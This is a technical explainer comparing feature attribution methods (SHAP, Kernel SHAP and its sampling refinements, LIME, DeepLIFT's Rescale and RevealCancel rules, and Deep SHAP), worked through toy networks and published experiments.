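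These examples are built for the purpose. The method, described in *The Explanation Game* (2025), is to draw a small decision tree in which the influential features are obvious and then choose output values that force their scores to zero. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that an irrelevant feature can outrank a relevant one in yes-or-no functions with any number of variables, and Létoffé and colleagues describe similar cases among smooth models. Constructed examples are a fair way to prove that such misleading scores are possible, but they don't show how often these scores occur in trained models, a question *A Refutation* left for later research.

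Critics have also changed their account of what is wrong. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) called the whole concept "fundamentally flawed" and suggested that some sets of features should not have counted as groups of players. By 2026, Létoffé and colleagues were keeping Shapley's formula and blaming the value function. They replace the average output with a logical test: v(S) is 1 if the values of the features in S guarantee the prediction, and 0 if they don't. In the table above, this correctly gives x₁ a score of 1 and x₂ a score of 0.

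For the sickness score, the new value function gives each symptom 1/2, because both symptoms are needed to guarantee a score of 2. The features' scores are never negative and always add up to 1. They measure how much each feature helps determine the prediction. Unlike SHAP values, they don't show whether the feature pushed the output up or down, or by how much.

Létoffé and colleagues compared the two kinds of score on eleven data sets, using a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to the top of each ranking. The average overlap was 0.84 for a decision tree that classified irises, between 0.3 and 0.4 for a logistic regression on census incomes, and 0.0 for a neural network that classified handwritten digits. They conclude that the main findings of the many publications that rely on SHAP need to be reassessed. The comparison supports that conclusion less strongly than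 they suggest, because it takes their own score as the standard, and scores that measure different things will often disagree.

The defenders they quote point to SHAP's record of important discoveries in leading journals and its more than 34,000 citations by May 2025. Létoffé and colleagues rightly reply that popularity does not establish rigour. A better defence is that zero is the correct average of x₁'s effects on the expected output, since x₁ raises that output when the features are added in one order and lowers it by the same amount in the other. The practical lesson, narrower than either side suggests, is that a SHAP value of zero doesn't mean the model ignores the feature.

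All of this assumes a fixed value function, and the uniqueness theorem does not determine which one to use. In a loan example in *RelShap* (Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026), filling in absent features differently moved the applicant's "life stage" from the top of the list to a score of exactly zero.

### Kernel SHAP: LIME with a different kernel

LIME's explanation is also a weighted sum over zeros and ones, so by the uniqueness argument it must give up something unless it happens to produce Shapley values. With its usual settings it doesn't. Lundberg and Lee asked which settings would, and the answer is Kernel SHAP. It fits the same kind of surrogate to the same kind of altered copies, by the same squared error, with no penalty for complexity and with this kernel:

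π(z′) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, s) · s · (M − s) ]

Here s is the number of features present in the copy, and C(M, s) is the number of ways to choose s features out of M. When s is 0 or M, the formula divides by zero and the weight is infinite, so the surrogate has to match the model exactly at those two points. Its intercept must equal the model's output with every feature absent, and the intercept plus all the attributions must equal the model's output for the real case.

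For ten features, the kernel looks nothing like LIME's default for text:

| Features removed | LIME's weight | Kernel SHAP's weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Infinite |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.0014 |
| 9 | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| 10 | Below 0.001 | Infinite |

The two columns use different scales, so only the pattern within each one matters. Unlike LIME, Kernel SHAP gives the same weight to a copy with one feature left as to a copy with one feature missing, and very little to copies in between. A single copy with one feature left or missing shows what that feature does alone or when added to all the others. Each mid-sized set also needs less weight because there are far more of them, with 252 sets of five features but only 10 sets of one.

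The sickness score takes a few lines. The intercept has to be 0, the healthy person's score. The two attributions have to add up to 2, so if the fever gets φ, the cough gets 2 − φ. That leaves the two people with a single symptom, who each have a score of 5 and a kernel weight of 1/2. The quantity to minimise is

½ (5 − φ)² + ½ (5 − (2 − φ))² = ½ (5 − φ)² + ½ (3 + φ)²

Its slope is −(5 − φ) + (3 + φ) = 2φ − 2, which is zero at φ = 1. Each symptom therefore gets +1, the same value the orders gave. The fit is poor for the two people in the middle, whose predicted score is 1 and true score is 5, but no better fit satisfies the constraints.

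Producing Shapley values depends on the choice of kernel as well as on matching the two end points. Liu, Parilina and Zhao (2026), in *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, list several other kernels that can be used with the same constraint on the total, including one that weights each set in proportion to its size. For example, three men with scores of 5, 4 and 0 share a prize of $5, which depends only on their best score. The size-weighted kernel gives them $2.78, $1.78 and $0.44, so the man who scored 0 gets a share, whereas the Shapley kernel gives them $3, $2 and $0.

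Unlike LIME, Kernel SHAP doesn't require the user to choose a kernel width, and its attributions are guaranteed to add up. For the sickness score, the attribution can't change from +1 to −3 with a setting, as LIME's did. Like LIME, Kernel SHAP switches features on and off, needs a stand-in for the absent ones, and reduces the model's behaviour to one weighted sum. It also draws sets of features at random when there are too many to try. It is less local than LIME, because half its evidence comes from copies with most of their features switched off.

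### Do people divide credit this way?

Lundberg and Lee tested their method against human judgement with two short tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for piecework. In one, 30 people saw the sickness score and divided the patient's score of 2 between fever and cough. In the other, 52 people read about the three men with scores of 5, 4 and 0 and divided the $5 among them.

In the second task, each man's Shapley share is the average amount he adds across all the orders in which the men could join. The man with 5 adds $5 if he joins before the man with 4, and $1 if he joins after. Each happens in half the orders, so he gets $3. The man with 4 adds $4 if he joins before the man with 5 and nothing if he joins after, so he gets $2. The third man never adds anything, so he gets nothing.

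People's answers agreed much more closely with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT. But Lundberg and Lee report only the most common answer in each task, so we don't know how many people gave it or what the others said.

The sickness task is weak evidence for Shapley values in particular. Fever and cough play identical roles, so any rule that treats them alike and divides a total of 2 must give each 1. The prize task is more informative because different rules give different splits. An equal split between the two men who scored would give $2.50 each, and a split in proportion to their scores would give about $2.78 and $2.22.

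Both tasks also asked people to divide a total. Lundberg and Lee assume that a good explanation is one that people who understand the model would give, but they tell those people what form the explanation should take. Someone asked instead what would happen if the fever went away would say that the score would rise by 3, and would understand the model just as well. The study supports the Shapley value as a way of sharing credit, but it doesn't show that people want an explanation to share credit.

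### Getting close with fewer evaluations

Calculating SHAP values exactly requires the model's output for every set of features. There are 1,024 sets for ten features and more than a billion for thirty, so most users estimate the values from a random sample of sets.

One way to estimate the attributions is to add features in random orders and average how much each one changes the prediction. Kernel SHAP instead draws random sets of features and fits the weighted sum to them, so every model evaluation helps estimate every attribution. Lundberg and Lee compared the two methods on two decision trees, one with ten features and one that used only three of its 100 features. Over 200 repeats at each sample size, Kernel SHAP needed fewer evaluations for the same accuracy, especially with an added penalty that favours short explanations. LIME's estimates could converge to quite different values, as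 expected with a different kernel.

Mayer and Wüthrich proved that Kernel SHAP's error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving the error takes four times as many samples. Most later improvements come from better ways of choosing the sets of inputs to sample.

**Paired sampling** evaluates each randomly drawn set of features along with its complement, the features the set leaves out. When the program draws random orders instead, it pairs each order with its reverse. Fever-then-cough gives fever +5 and cough −3, and the reverse gives fever −3 and cough +5, so a single pair gives the exact average of +1 each. Mayer and Wüthrich proved that one pair is enough for any number of features if the model has no interactions among three or more features. In any order, the later of two interacting features receives their whole interaction, so averaging an order with its reverse gives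 each feature half. Mayer and Wüthrich also proved a similar result for Kernel SHAP.

Li, Yu and Low (*Adalina*, 2026) studied how pairing affects unbiased Kernel SHAP, a variant that averages weighted outputs instead of fitting a regression. They proved that pairing helps when a set and its complement tend to give outputs of the same sign, as they always do when the output is a probability. When outputs can be positive or negative, pairing sometimes made the estimates worse. Their experiments matched the theory.

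**Leverage-score sampling** favors data points with high leverage scores, which measure how strongly a regression's fit depends on each point. Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026) explain in *PolySHAP* that for Kernel SHAP, this means picking a set size at random, with every size equally likely, and then picking any set of that size. With ten features, about 20% of the original method's draws are sets with a single feature and 7% are sets of five. With leverage sampling, each size gets 11% of the draws.

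Leverage sampling guarantees that the fit is very likely to be almost as good as the fit to all the sets, with a number of draws that grows only slightly faster than the number of features. Fumagalli and colleagues cite a recent benchmark that puts leverage sampling and ordinary Kernel SHAP among the four most accurate methods. For the unbiased variant, Li and colleagues found that the best mix of set sizes lies between the original mix and the leverage mix, provided the model's outputs stay within fixed limits.

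*Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation* (Aanes, 2026) describes a method that prevents the program from drawing the same set twice. Its accuracy was about the same as that of shapr, a good existing package. The main benefit is a way to calculate error bars for the attributions, which would let a user see whether the order of the top two features could be due to chance.

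**PolySHAP.** Kernel SHAP fits a weighted sum to the model, even though the model usually isn't a weighted sum. Fumagalli and colleagues instead fit a polynomial, which has extra terms for pairs or triples of features, and calculate its Shapley values. The calculation is easy because each interaction is split equally among its features. For the sickness score, the fit gives 5a + 5b − 8ab, and the fever gets 5 − 8/2 = 1. The −8 explains why the two symptoms cancel, but PolySHAP reports only the final +1 for the fever.

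Fumagalli and colleagues tested PolySHAP on 15 prediction tasks with 8 to 101 features, using 30 cases from each and up to 20,000 evaluations per case. With ordinary sampling, adding pairs of features to the fit reduced the error, and adding triples reduced it further. With paired sampling, adding pairs of features made no difference. They proved that paired Kernel SHAP already gives exactly the same answer as a paired fit that includes every pair of features, which also explains why paired sampling had worked so well.

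PolySHAP therefore improves estimates in practice only once it includes triples of features. With triples, it gave the best estimates on several tables with up to 30 features, including tables of house prices and cancer diagnoses. With 60 or more features, the gain was modest. Sixty features form 34,220 triples, more than the largest number of evaluations in the test, so the program could include only a few of them.

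To reduce noise in its estimates of Shapley values, Adalina subtracts a running average of the model outputs it has seen. Adding a constant to every output doesn't change any Shapley value, but it can make an estimate noisier. If a model's outputs all lie between 999 and 1,001, an estimate that averages weighted outputs has to cancel out a constant of about 1,000 to detect a difference of one. Adalina's memory use grows in proportion to the number of features, while that of some other methods grows with the square of that number. Li and colleagues ran it on data sets with up to 3,072 features.

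They proved that the subtraction reduces the error, and Adalina did consistently well on relatives of the Shapley value that weight the sets differently. For the Shapley value itself, unbiased Kernel SHAP was sometimes significantly better, so it is doubtful that switching to Adalina would help someone who only wants SHAP values. Adalina also adds little to naive pairing, because a constant already cancels in the difference between a set and its complement.

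Estimating Shapley values more accurately doesn't always produce a more useful ranking of features. Liu and colleagues ranked features by their importance to a whole model, then retrained the model without the top ones, reasoning that its performance should drop sharply if the ranking was good. They could calculate exact Shapley values in four settings, and the ranking based on those values reduced performance the most in only one.

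## DeepLIFT: tracing differences from a reference through the network

DeepLIFT explains a prediction by comparing it with the network's output for a neutral input, the reference. It runs the network on both inputs and measures how much each neuron's output differs between the two runs. Then it works backwards from the final output, dividing the difference among the neurons of each earlier layer until it reaches the inputs. Because DeepLIFT uses the network's weights, it needs only the two runs and one backward pass, while Kernel SHAP runs the model again for every set of features it tries.

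DeepLIFT first appeared in a preprint by Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), *Not Just A Black Box*, with a single rule for ReLUs and similar neurons. The 2017 paper added another rule for inputs that cancel each other out. Both papers start from cases where the gradient gives a bad explanation.

### Where gradients go wrong

Gradients take little compute, since one backward pass gives the gradient for every input. A common attribution method, gradient × input, multiplies each input's gradient by its value. This works perfectly for a plain weighted sum, but a single ReLU neuron can make it fail.

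One problem is saturation, which Shrikumar and colleagues show with a network of two inputs:

h = max(0, 1 − i₁ − i₂), y = 1 − h

With both inputs at 0, the neuron h is 1 and y is 0. With both at 1, h is 0 and y is 1. The inputs must have caused the rise in y, since nothing else changed. But h stays at 0 if either input moves slightly, so the gradient is zero for both. Setting one input back to 0 doesn't change y either, because the other is enough to keep h at 0, so testing the inputs one at a time suggests that neither matters.

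In a similar example from the 2016 preprint, the output falls from 0.5 at the reference to 0.1 when both inputs are −1. It falls because a ReLU neuron has switched off, and a neuron that is off has a gradient of zero. DeepLIFT still divides the −0.4 change in output between the two inputs, assigning them about −0.13 and −0.27.

The other problem is a sudden jump at the point where a ReLU switches on. Take a neuron with a bias of −10, so that y = max(0, x − 10):

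| Input x | Output | Gradient × input: credit to x | Gradient × input: credit to the bias | Difference from the output at x = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10.1 | 0.1 | 10.1 | −10 | 0.1 |
| 12 | 2 | 12 | −10 | 2 |

Between the first two rows, the output hardly changes, but the credit to x jumps from 0 to 10.1. A large negative credit to the bias offsets this jump in the total. The differences in the last column rise smoothly. DeepLIFT uses differences like these and never gives credit to a bias.

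### Differences, multipliers and the chain rule

Write t for a neuron's output on the case being explained and t⁰ for its output on the reference. The difference from reference is Δt = t − t⁰. For any set of neurons x₁, …, xₙ that together determine t, DeepLIFT assigns contributions C that satisfy

Σ C(Δxᵢ, Δt) = Δt

Shrikumar and colleagues call this property summation-to-delta. It is the same property as local accuracy, and it holds at every layer as well as for the whole network.

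A multiplier is a contribution divided by the difference that produced it:

m(Δx, Δt) = C(Δx, Δt) / Δx

It resembles a gradient, but a gradient is a rate of change over a vanishingly small step, while a multiplier covers the whole step from the reference to the actual value. Multipliers also combine as gradients do. If an input xᵢ affects the output z through the neurons yⱼ, then

m(Δxᵢ, Δz) = Σⱼ m(Δxᵢ, Δyⱼ) · m(Δyⱼ, Δz)

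This chain rule makes DeepLIFT fast. The method only has to find the multipliers between neighbouring layers, and one backward pass then multiplies them along each route to an input and adds the results across routes. Each input's attribution is its multiplier times its difference from reference.

Summation-to-delta fixes the total but usually not the shares. Those come from the rules for neighbouring layers.

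### The Linear and Rescale rules

**The Linear rule** covers the weighted sum inside a neuron. If y = b + Σ wᵢxᵢ, then Δy = Σ wᵢΔxᵢ, because the bias b is the same in both runs and cancels. Each input contributes wᵢΔxᵢ, so its multiplier is its weight wᵢ.

**The Rescale rule** covers the function that follows the sum, such as a ReLU. This function has only one input, which must therefore receive the whole difference:

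m(Δx, Δy) = Δy / Δx

When Δx is close to zero the division becomes unstable, and DeepLIFT uses the ordinary gradient instead.

In the saturated network, the total input to h falls from 1 to −1, a difference of −2, and the output of h falls from 1 to 0, a difference of −1. The multiplier of h is therefore −1 / −2 = 0.5. Each input enters h with a weight of −1, and h enters the output with a weight of −1, so each input's multiplier is (−1) · 0.5 · (−1) = 0.5. Both attributions are 0.5, and they add up to the rise of 1 in the network's output.

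The sickness score takes the same few steps, with a healthy person as the reference:

| | Healthy person | Patient | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fever | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Cough | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total entering the ReLU neuron | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| Output of the ReLU neuron | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Score | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The ReLU neuron's multiplier is 1/2. Fever adds 5 to the score directly and 0.5 · (−8) = −4 through the neuron, for a total of +1. Cough also contributes +1 by the same calculation, and the two contributions add up to the patient's score of 2.

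The gradient gives −3 because the neuron is on for this patient, and its slope there is 1. DeepLIFT uses a slope of 0.5 because the neuron's total rose by 2 but only the upper half of that rise was above the threshold. Integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along the path from the healthy person to the patient, also gives +1, since the neuron is on for half of the path.

The neuron's bias of −1 causes the disagreement with the gradient. In *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight*, Koenen and Wright (2023) state that Rescale gives the same result as gradient × input if the reference is all zeros and the neurons' functions give 0 for 0. The sickness network meets both conditions, yet the two methods give +1 and −3. For this to hold, the neurons must also have no biases, but trained networks usually have them. When all three conditions are met, a ReLU's reference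 total is zero, so Δy/Δx equals its slope.

Like SHAP scores, DeepLIFT scores are easy to misread. According to the notes to kundajelab's *DeepLIFT*, the inventors' software, a negative score means the input moved the output below its reference value, while unimportant inputs have scores near zero.

### RevealCancel: when inputs cancel

Rescale has a blind spot of its own. The smaller of two numbers can be written with one ReLU:

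min(a, b) = a − max(0, a − b)

Let a = 2 and b = 1, with a reference of zero for both. The ReLU's input and output are both 1, so its multiplier is 1. a contributes 2 directly and −2 through the neuron, for a total of 0, while b contributes +1, all through the neuron. Rescale therefore attributes the whole output of 1 to b. Shrikumar and colleagues consider this misleading because both inputs are relevant to a minimum. If a were 0, b would have no effect on the output.

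**The RevealCancel rule** separates the positive and negative parts of the difference entering a neuron, Δx⁺ and Δx⁻. It asks how much each part changes the neuron's output when it arrives first and when it arrives second, and takes the average:

Δy⁺ = ½ [f(x⁰ + Δx⁺) − f(x⁰)] + ½ [f(x⁰ + Δx⁻ + Δx⁺) − f(x⁰ + Δx⁻)]

Δy⁻ = ½ [f(x⁰ + Δx⁻) − f(x⁰)] + ½ [f(x⁰ + Δx⁺ + Δx⁻) − f(x⁰ + Δx⁺)]

f is the neuron's function and x⁰ is its reference total. Δy⁺ and Δy⁻ are the Shapley values of a game with two players, the positive part and the negative part. The multiplier is Δy⁺/Δx⁺ for the positive part and Δy⁻/Δx⁻ for the negative part.

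In the example, the positive part is +2, from a, and the negative part is −1, from b. The positive part raises the ReLU's output by 2 if it is added first and by 1 if it is added second, an average of 1.5. The negative part has no effect if it is added first, because the output is already 0, and lowers the output by 1 if it is added second, an average of −0.5. The network subtracts the ReLU's output, so a's contribution is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 and b's is 0 + 0.5 = 0.5.

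| Method | a = 2 | b = 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| DeepLIFT, RevealCancel | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

It is less clear that (0, 1) is a mistake, because only b limits the output at this point, so raising a from 2 to 3 changes nothing. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), which introduced integrated gradients, calls the preference for one answer over the other somewhat subjective. RevealCancel suits a user who wants to know which inputs the result depended on, including those that no longer limit it.

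RevealCancel gives the same result as Rescale on the sickness score. Both symptoms raise the ReLU neuron's input, so the difference has no negative part to separate, and each symptom again gets +1.

Shrikumar and colleagues still prefer Rescale where a neuron's threshold is meant to filter out noise. Suppose a ReLU has a bias of −5 and receives +6 from one input and −4 from another, with a reference of zero for both. Its total is −3, so it stays off, as it did at the reference. Rescale therefore assigns both inputs a contribution of 0. RevealCancel assigns them +0.5 and −0.5, because the +6 alone would have switched the neuron on. If those inputs were random fluctuations, RevealCancel's explanation would include that noise.

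The inventors' software therefore offers a combination for genomics that uses Rescale in convolutional layers, which slide the same small detector across an image or sequence, and RevealCancel in fully connected layers, where every neuron receives the output of the whole previous layer. kundajelab warn that three popular alternative implementations, including the one in the SHAP package, don't support RevealCancel, so an analysis labelled "DeepLIFT" often uses only Rescale. Koenen and Wright's package for the R language offers both, with Rescale as the default.

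### Why the logit is the better target

DeepLIFT can explain either the final probability or the logit it is computed from, and Shrikumar and colleagues recommend the logit. In their example, the logit is the sum of two inputs, x₁ + x₂, and both inputs have a reference of zero, so the reference probability is 0.5.

| x₁ | x₂ | Probability | Contributions to the probability | Contributions to the logit |
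|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | Almost 1 | 0.5 and 0 | 50 and 0 |
| 100 | 100 | Almost 1 | 0.25 and 0.25 | 100 and 100 |

In the second row x₁ is twice as large, but its contribution to the probability has halved. The probability can't rise by more than 0.5 from its reference, so the two inputs have to share that amount. A user who compared scores across cases would think x₁ had become less important. (The paper gives the second probability as close to 0, which is a slip.)

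With more than two classes, a pixel can change the logits without affecting the prediction. This is because the softmax, the function that turns the logits into probabilities, gives the same result if every logit rises by the same amount. A pixel that adds 3 to the logits of all ten digits would still score 3 for each digit. Shrikumar and colleagues correct this by subtracting the pixel's average contribution over all classes, which reduces each score in this example to 0.

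### Turning an eight into a three

In 2017, Shrikumar and colleagues tested DeepLIFT on MNIST, a standard dataset of small handwritten-digit images. Their network had two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer before the softmax, and classified 99.2% of the test images correctly. They used an all-black image as the reference because the digits appear on a black background.

The experiment tested how well each method identified the pixels to erase to make one digit look like another to the network, for example an 8 like a 3 or a 6. The procedure subtracted each pixel's score for the target digit from its score for the original digit, then erased the pixels with the largest positive differences, up to 157 of them, or 20% of the image. Success was measured by how far the log-odds, the difference between the two digits' logits, moved towards the target. Each conversion used 1,000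 test images of the original digit.

DeepLIFT with RevealCancel did better than gradient × input, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals during the backward pass. Guided backpropagation did poorly, perhaps because a method that discards evidence against a digit can't easily tell two digits apart. DeepLIFT did worse when Rescale replaced RevealCancel on various layers.

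Integrated gradients, which avoids both saturation and threshold jumps, did no better than gradient × input here. Shrikumar and colleagues infer that neither problem is common on these images. DeepLIFT's success in this test therefore comes from how it treats inputs that cancel each other out, not from avoiding the two problems that motivated it. Erasing a pixel returns it to black, its reference value, so the test also favors scores that measure differences from black. Integrated gradients had the same advantage because it used the same reference. The test did not include LIME or SHAP.

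### Finding planted motifs in DNA

For the other experiment, Shrikumar and colleagues made artificial DNA in which they knew where the meaningful parts were. GATA1 and TAL1 are proteins that regulate genes by binding to short stretches of DNA. Each recognises a family of similar stretches, called a motif. The researchers generated random sequences of 200 letters and planted up to three copies of a motif at random places. A quarter of the sequences contained both motifs, a quarter only GATA1's, a quarter only TAL1's, and a quarter neither.

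One network learned three yes-or-no tasks: whether both motifs were present, whether GATA1 was present, and whether TAL1 was present. The paper numbers these tasks 1 to 3 in one place and 0 to 2 in another, so it is safer to identify them by content. The reference used the average frequencies of the four letters at every position (0.3 each for A and T, 0.2 each for C and G) rather than a real sequence.

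For every test sequence, the experimenters found the five stretches most similar to each motif and added up the importance each method gave them. A good method should give TAL1 stretches high scores on the TAL1 task and low ones on the GATA1 task, with higher scores for closer matches. On the task that requires both motifs, it should give each motif more credit when the other is present.

| Method | Main result |
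|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation × input | Credited TAL1 on the GATA1 task, and missed the dependence between the motifs |
| Gradient × input | Scores jumped at a certain closeness of match and hardly rose beyond it; sometimes missed TAL1 on the "both" task |
| Integrated gradients | Scores rose gradually; sometimes missed TAL1 on the "both" task |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale everywhere | Scores rose gradually; sometimes missed TAL1 on the "both" task |
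| DeepLIFT, RevealCancel everywhere | Found both motifs, with more noise |
| DeepLIFT, RevealCancel in the fully connected layer only | Found both motifs, with less noise |

The gradient's scores jump because of the threshold problem from the one-neuron example, which here appears in a trained network. The jump made gradient × input highlight stretches that resembled a motif only weakly and by chance. The "both" task shows Rescale's weakness, because a network that has to detect two things together computes something like a minimum.

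The mixed version performed best, which supports the argument about noise. Convolutional neurons in such a network act as motif detectors, and one that doesn't activate has usually received only random letters. On the digits, however, RevealCancel on every layer worked better. A user with a new kind of data can't tell in advance which version to use, and real DNA has no planted motifs to check the results against.

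The planted motifs also show what is in the sequence, which may not be what the network uses. If the network had learned to ignore some weak copies of TAL1, a faithful explanation would assign them no importance, and the test would count that as an error. The methods can still be compared with each other because they all explained the same network, but their absolute scores are harder to interpret.

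### Same function, different explanation

LIME and Kernel SHAP depend only on the model's outputs, so two models that always give the same output get the same explanation, apart from chance in the sampling. This property is called implementation invariance. DeepLIFT lacks it. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan raised the objection in *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) and a year later supplied a counterexample with two small networks:

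f = max(0, max(0, x₁) − 1 − max(0, x₂))

g = max(0, max(0, x₁ − 1) − max(0, x₂))

In f the 1 comes off after the first ReLU, and in g before it. That only matters when x₁ is below 1, and then both networks output 0. They are the same function. For x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1 both output 1, and with a reference of zeros the attributions in Sundararajan and colleagues are:

| Method | Network f: x₁ and x₂ | Network g: x₁ and x₂ |
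|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 1.5 and −0.5 | 1.5 and −0.5 |
| DeepLIFT (2016 version) | 1.5 and −0.5 | 2 and −1 |

In f, the last ReLU's total goes from −1 to 1 while its output goes from 0 to 1, so its multiplier of 0.5 halves both inputs' contributions. In g, the last ReLU's total starts at 0 and its multiplier is 1. The threshold is instead in the first ReLU on x₁'s side, whose multiplier of 2/3 reduces x₁'s contribution from 3 to 2 and leaves x₂'s at −1.

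True gradients don't have this problem, because multiplying them through the layers always gives the slope of the whole function, whatever the layers are. Multipliers are only guaranteed to produce the right total. When several inputs share that total, the intermediate neurons affect how much of it each input receives.

*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) justifies invariance on the grounds that, without it, an attribution may carry information about the network's architecture as well as about the function the network computes. Two hospitals could have models that make the same prediction for every patient, yet the explanations for a patient could differ between them.

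The counterexample works only against Rescale, because RevealCancel gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks. But RevealCancel isn't invariant either, and it can fail in a worse way, by giving credit to an input that has no effect on the output. Suppose two neurons p and q each copy the same input x, and the output is max(0, c + p − q). The copies cancel, so the output is max(0, c) whatever x is. Let c and x both be 1, with a reference of zeros. The positive part entering the last neuron is 2 and the negative part is −1, as in the example of the minimum, so they again change the output by 1.5 and −0.5. Their multipliers are therefore 0.75 and 0.5. The input x gets 0.75 through p and −0.5 through q, for a total of 0.25, whereas Rescale correctly gives it 0.

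A similar construction has caused a related method, layer-wise relevance propagation, to assign credit wrongly in image networks. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) tested the method on networks whose output depended on one part of a picture and had no connection to the rest. The experimenters added a layer whose neurons cancelled in pairs. This left the function unchanged, but under one common rule, nearly all the credit moved to the disconnected parts. The experimenters designed this layer to cause trouble, and ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything so extreme.

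DeepLIFT's inventors had met a milder form of the problem in 2016. A network for DNA receives four inputs for each position, one per letter. Exactly one of them is 1, and the other three are 0. Adding the same number to all four weights and subtracting it from the bias doesn't change the output for any real sequence, but it changes the credit the position receives if the reference is all zeros. Shrikumar and colleagues advised shifting the weights so that they average zero. The reference they used in 2017 also removes the problem for a position's total score. Its four letter frequencies add up to 1, as the inputs do, so the added number cancels.

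Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018) concede in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* that DeepLIFT could give "slightly different results" for equivalent networks because it uses their internal structure, and that some people may prefer integrated gradients for this reason. They defend DeepLIFT on its performance. In one convolutional layer of the digit network, they chose the 10% of neurons whose outputs differed most from their reference outputs and reset them to the reference. They then compared the actual change in the network's output with the change that the neurons' scores predicted.

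| Method | Average error, first layer | Average error, second layer | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, 10 steps | 458 | 256 | 564 seconds |
| Gradient × difference from reference | 457 | 255 | 14 seconds |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale only | 454 | 255 | 14 seconds |
| DeepLIFT, mixed rules | 422 | 146 | 15 seconds |

The mixed version, with RevealCancel in the fully connected layers, was clearly more accurate in the second layer, and integrated gradients took almost 40 times as long. Part of that difference in time came from an implementation that the experimenters say they could have made more efficient. They used the same network as before but scored hidden neurons instead of pixels, and even the plain gradient did about as well as integrated gradients. This is one favourable case, but it shows that an explanation can depend on a network's internals and still predict well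 what happens when parts of the network are reset.

Independent researchers and DeepLIFT's inventors both found that Rescale's scores correlate very highly with those of integrated gradients in practice. Large disagreements between equivalent networks are therefore unlikely in ordinary use, though a high average correlation doesn't rule them out in a particular person's case.

DeepLIFT reports one number per input, not the steps the network takes to reach its output. A user who sees 2 and −1 instead of 1.5 and −0.5 learns nothing about where the threshold was. This weakens another possible defence of DeepLIFT, which is that people want those steps explained too, so different explanations might be right for two networks that reach the same output by different steps.

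### DeepLIFT beside LIME

DeepLIFT draws no random copies, so running it twice with the same reference gives the same answer, and it has no kernel width to set. It can score every pixel separately, while LIME has to group pixels into patches to keep the number of features manageable. DeepLIFT's scores also add up to the difference between the outputs for the input and the reference, which LIME's don't.

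The saturated network shows how the kernel width can affect LIME's weights. The output is 1 unless both inputs are absent, so adding an input raises it by 1 if the other is absent and by 0 if the other is present. LIME gives each input a weighted average of these two effects. With a very wide kernel, each input gets 0.5, as in DeepLIFT. With a very narrow one, each gets a weight close to 0, and the explanation misses both causes. Sundararajan and colleagues make the same criticism in general terms, arguing that the region LIME explores may not extend beyond the flat part of the function.

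DeepLIFT still works on the flat part because its reference lies outside it, so the choice of reference matters as much as the kernel width does for LIME. The user also has to choose between the rules, and needs access to the network itself and software that has a rule for every operation in the network. DeepLIFT was not designed for networks that multiply neurons' outputs together, as transformers do.

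DeepLIFT's access to the network's internals doesn't guarantee a more faithful explanation than LIME's. In *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods on three prediction tasks from hospital records, with three networks for each task. They removed the features that each method ranked as important or unimportant and measured how far the predicted probability fell. DeepLIFT did better than LIME in five of the nine combinations of task and network, and worse in four.

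## How close DeepLIFT comes to SHAP

On the sickness score, DeepLIFT and SHAP both give each symptom +1 because the two symptoms are symmetrical. With less symmetrical inputs the methods differ, although each includes ideas from the other.

### How the methods shaped each other

The 2016 DeepLIFT preprint by Shrikumar and colleagues doesn't mention Shapley values, but the rule it suggests for cases where a network multiplies two numbers produces them. The rule gives each number the average of its effect when it changes first and its effect when it changes second.

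Later that year, Lundberg and Lee (2016), in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, observed that LIME's and DeepLIFT's explanations have the same additive form. They argued that Shapley values are the best choice of attributions and that DeepLIFT approximates them very quickly. Their assumptions included symmetry, which is missing from the list of conditions in their 2017 paper.

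They also called DeepLIFT's rules "intuitive, but arbitrary" and proposed using Shapley values to choose better ones. Their example was the maximum function, where the preprint's rule gives all the credit to the largest input. For the three men who shared a $5 prize, the top scorer would get the whole $5 instead of his Shapley share of $3.

In 2017, Shrikumar and colleagues credited Lundberg and Lee with connecting DeepLIFT to Shapley values, and introduced RevealCancel to approximate those values better. They listed how to handle the maximum function as an open problem. Lundberg and Lee solved it in the SHAP paper, and used DeepLIFT's chain rule in a new method, Deep SHAP.

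### Deep SHAP

Kernel SHAP treats the network as a sealed box and has to run it many times. Deep SHAP takes advantage of the fact that a network consists of small parts whose Shapley values are easy to calculate. It works in four steps:

1. For each part, calculate the Shapley values of its inputs.
2. Divide each Shapley value by that input's difference from the reference, which gives a multiplier.
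3. Combine the multipliers backwards through the network with DeepLIFT's chain rule.
4. Multiply each original input's combined multiplier by its difference from the reference.

The first step gives the same result as DeepLIFT's Linear rule for a weighted sum and its Rescale rule for a ReLU. Deep SHAP with one reference is therefore the same as DeepLIFT with Rescale in a network with only weighted sums and ReLUs. The two differ at layers such as max pooling, which keeps only the largest of several neighbouring values. The number of steps in Lundberg and Lee's procedure for the maximum grows with the square of the number of inputs, while the computation required by the general formula more than doubles with each extra input.

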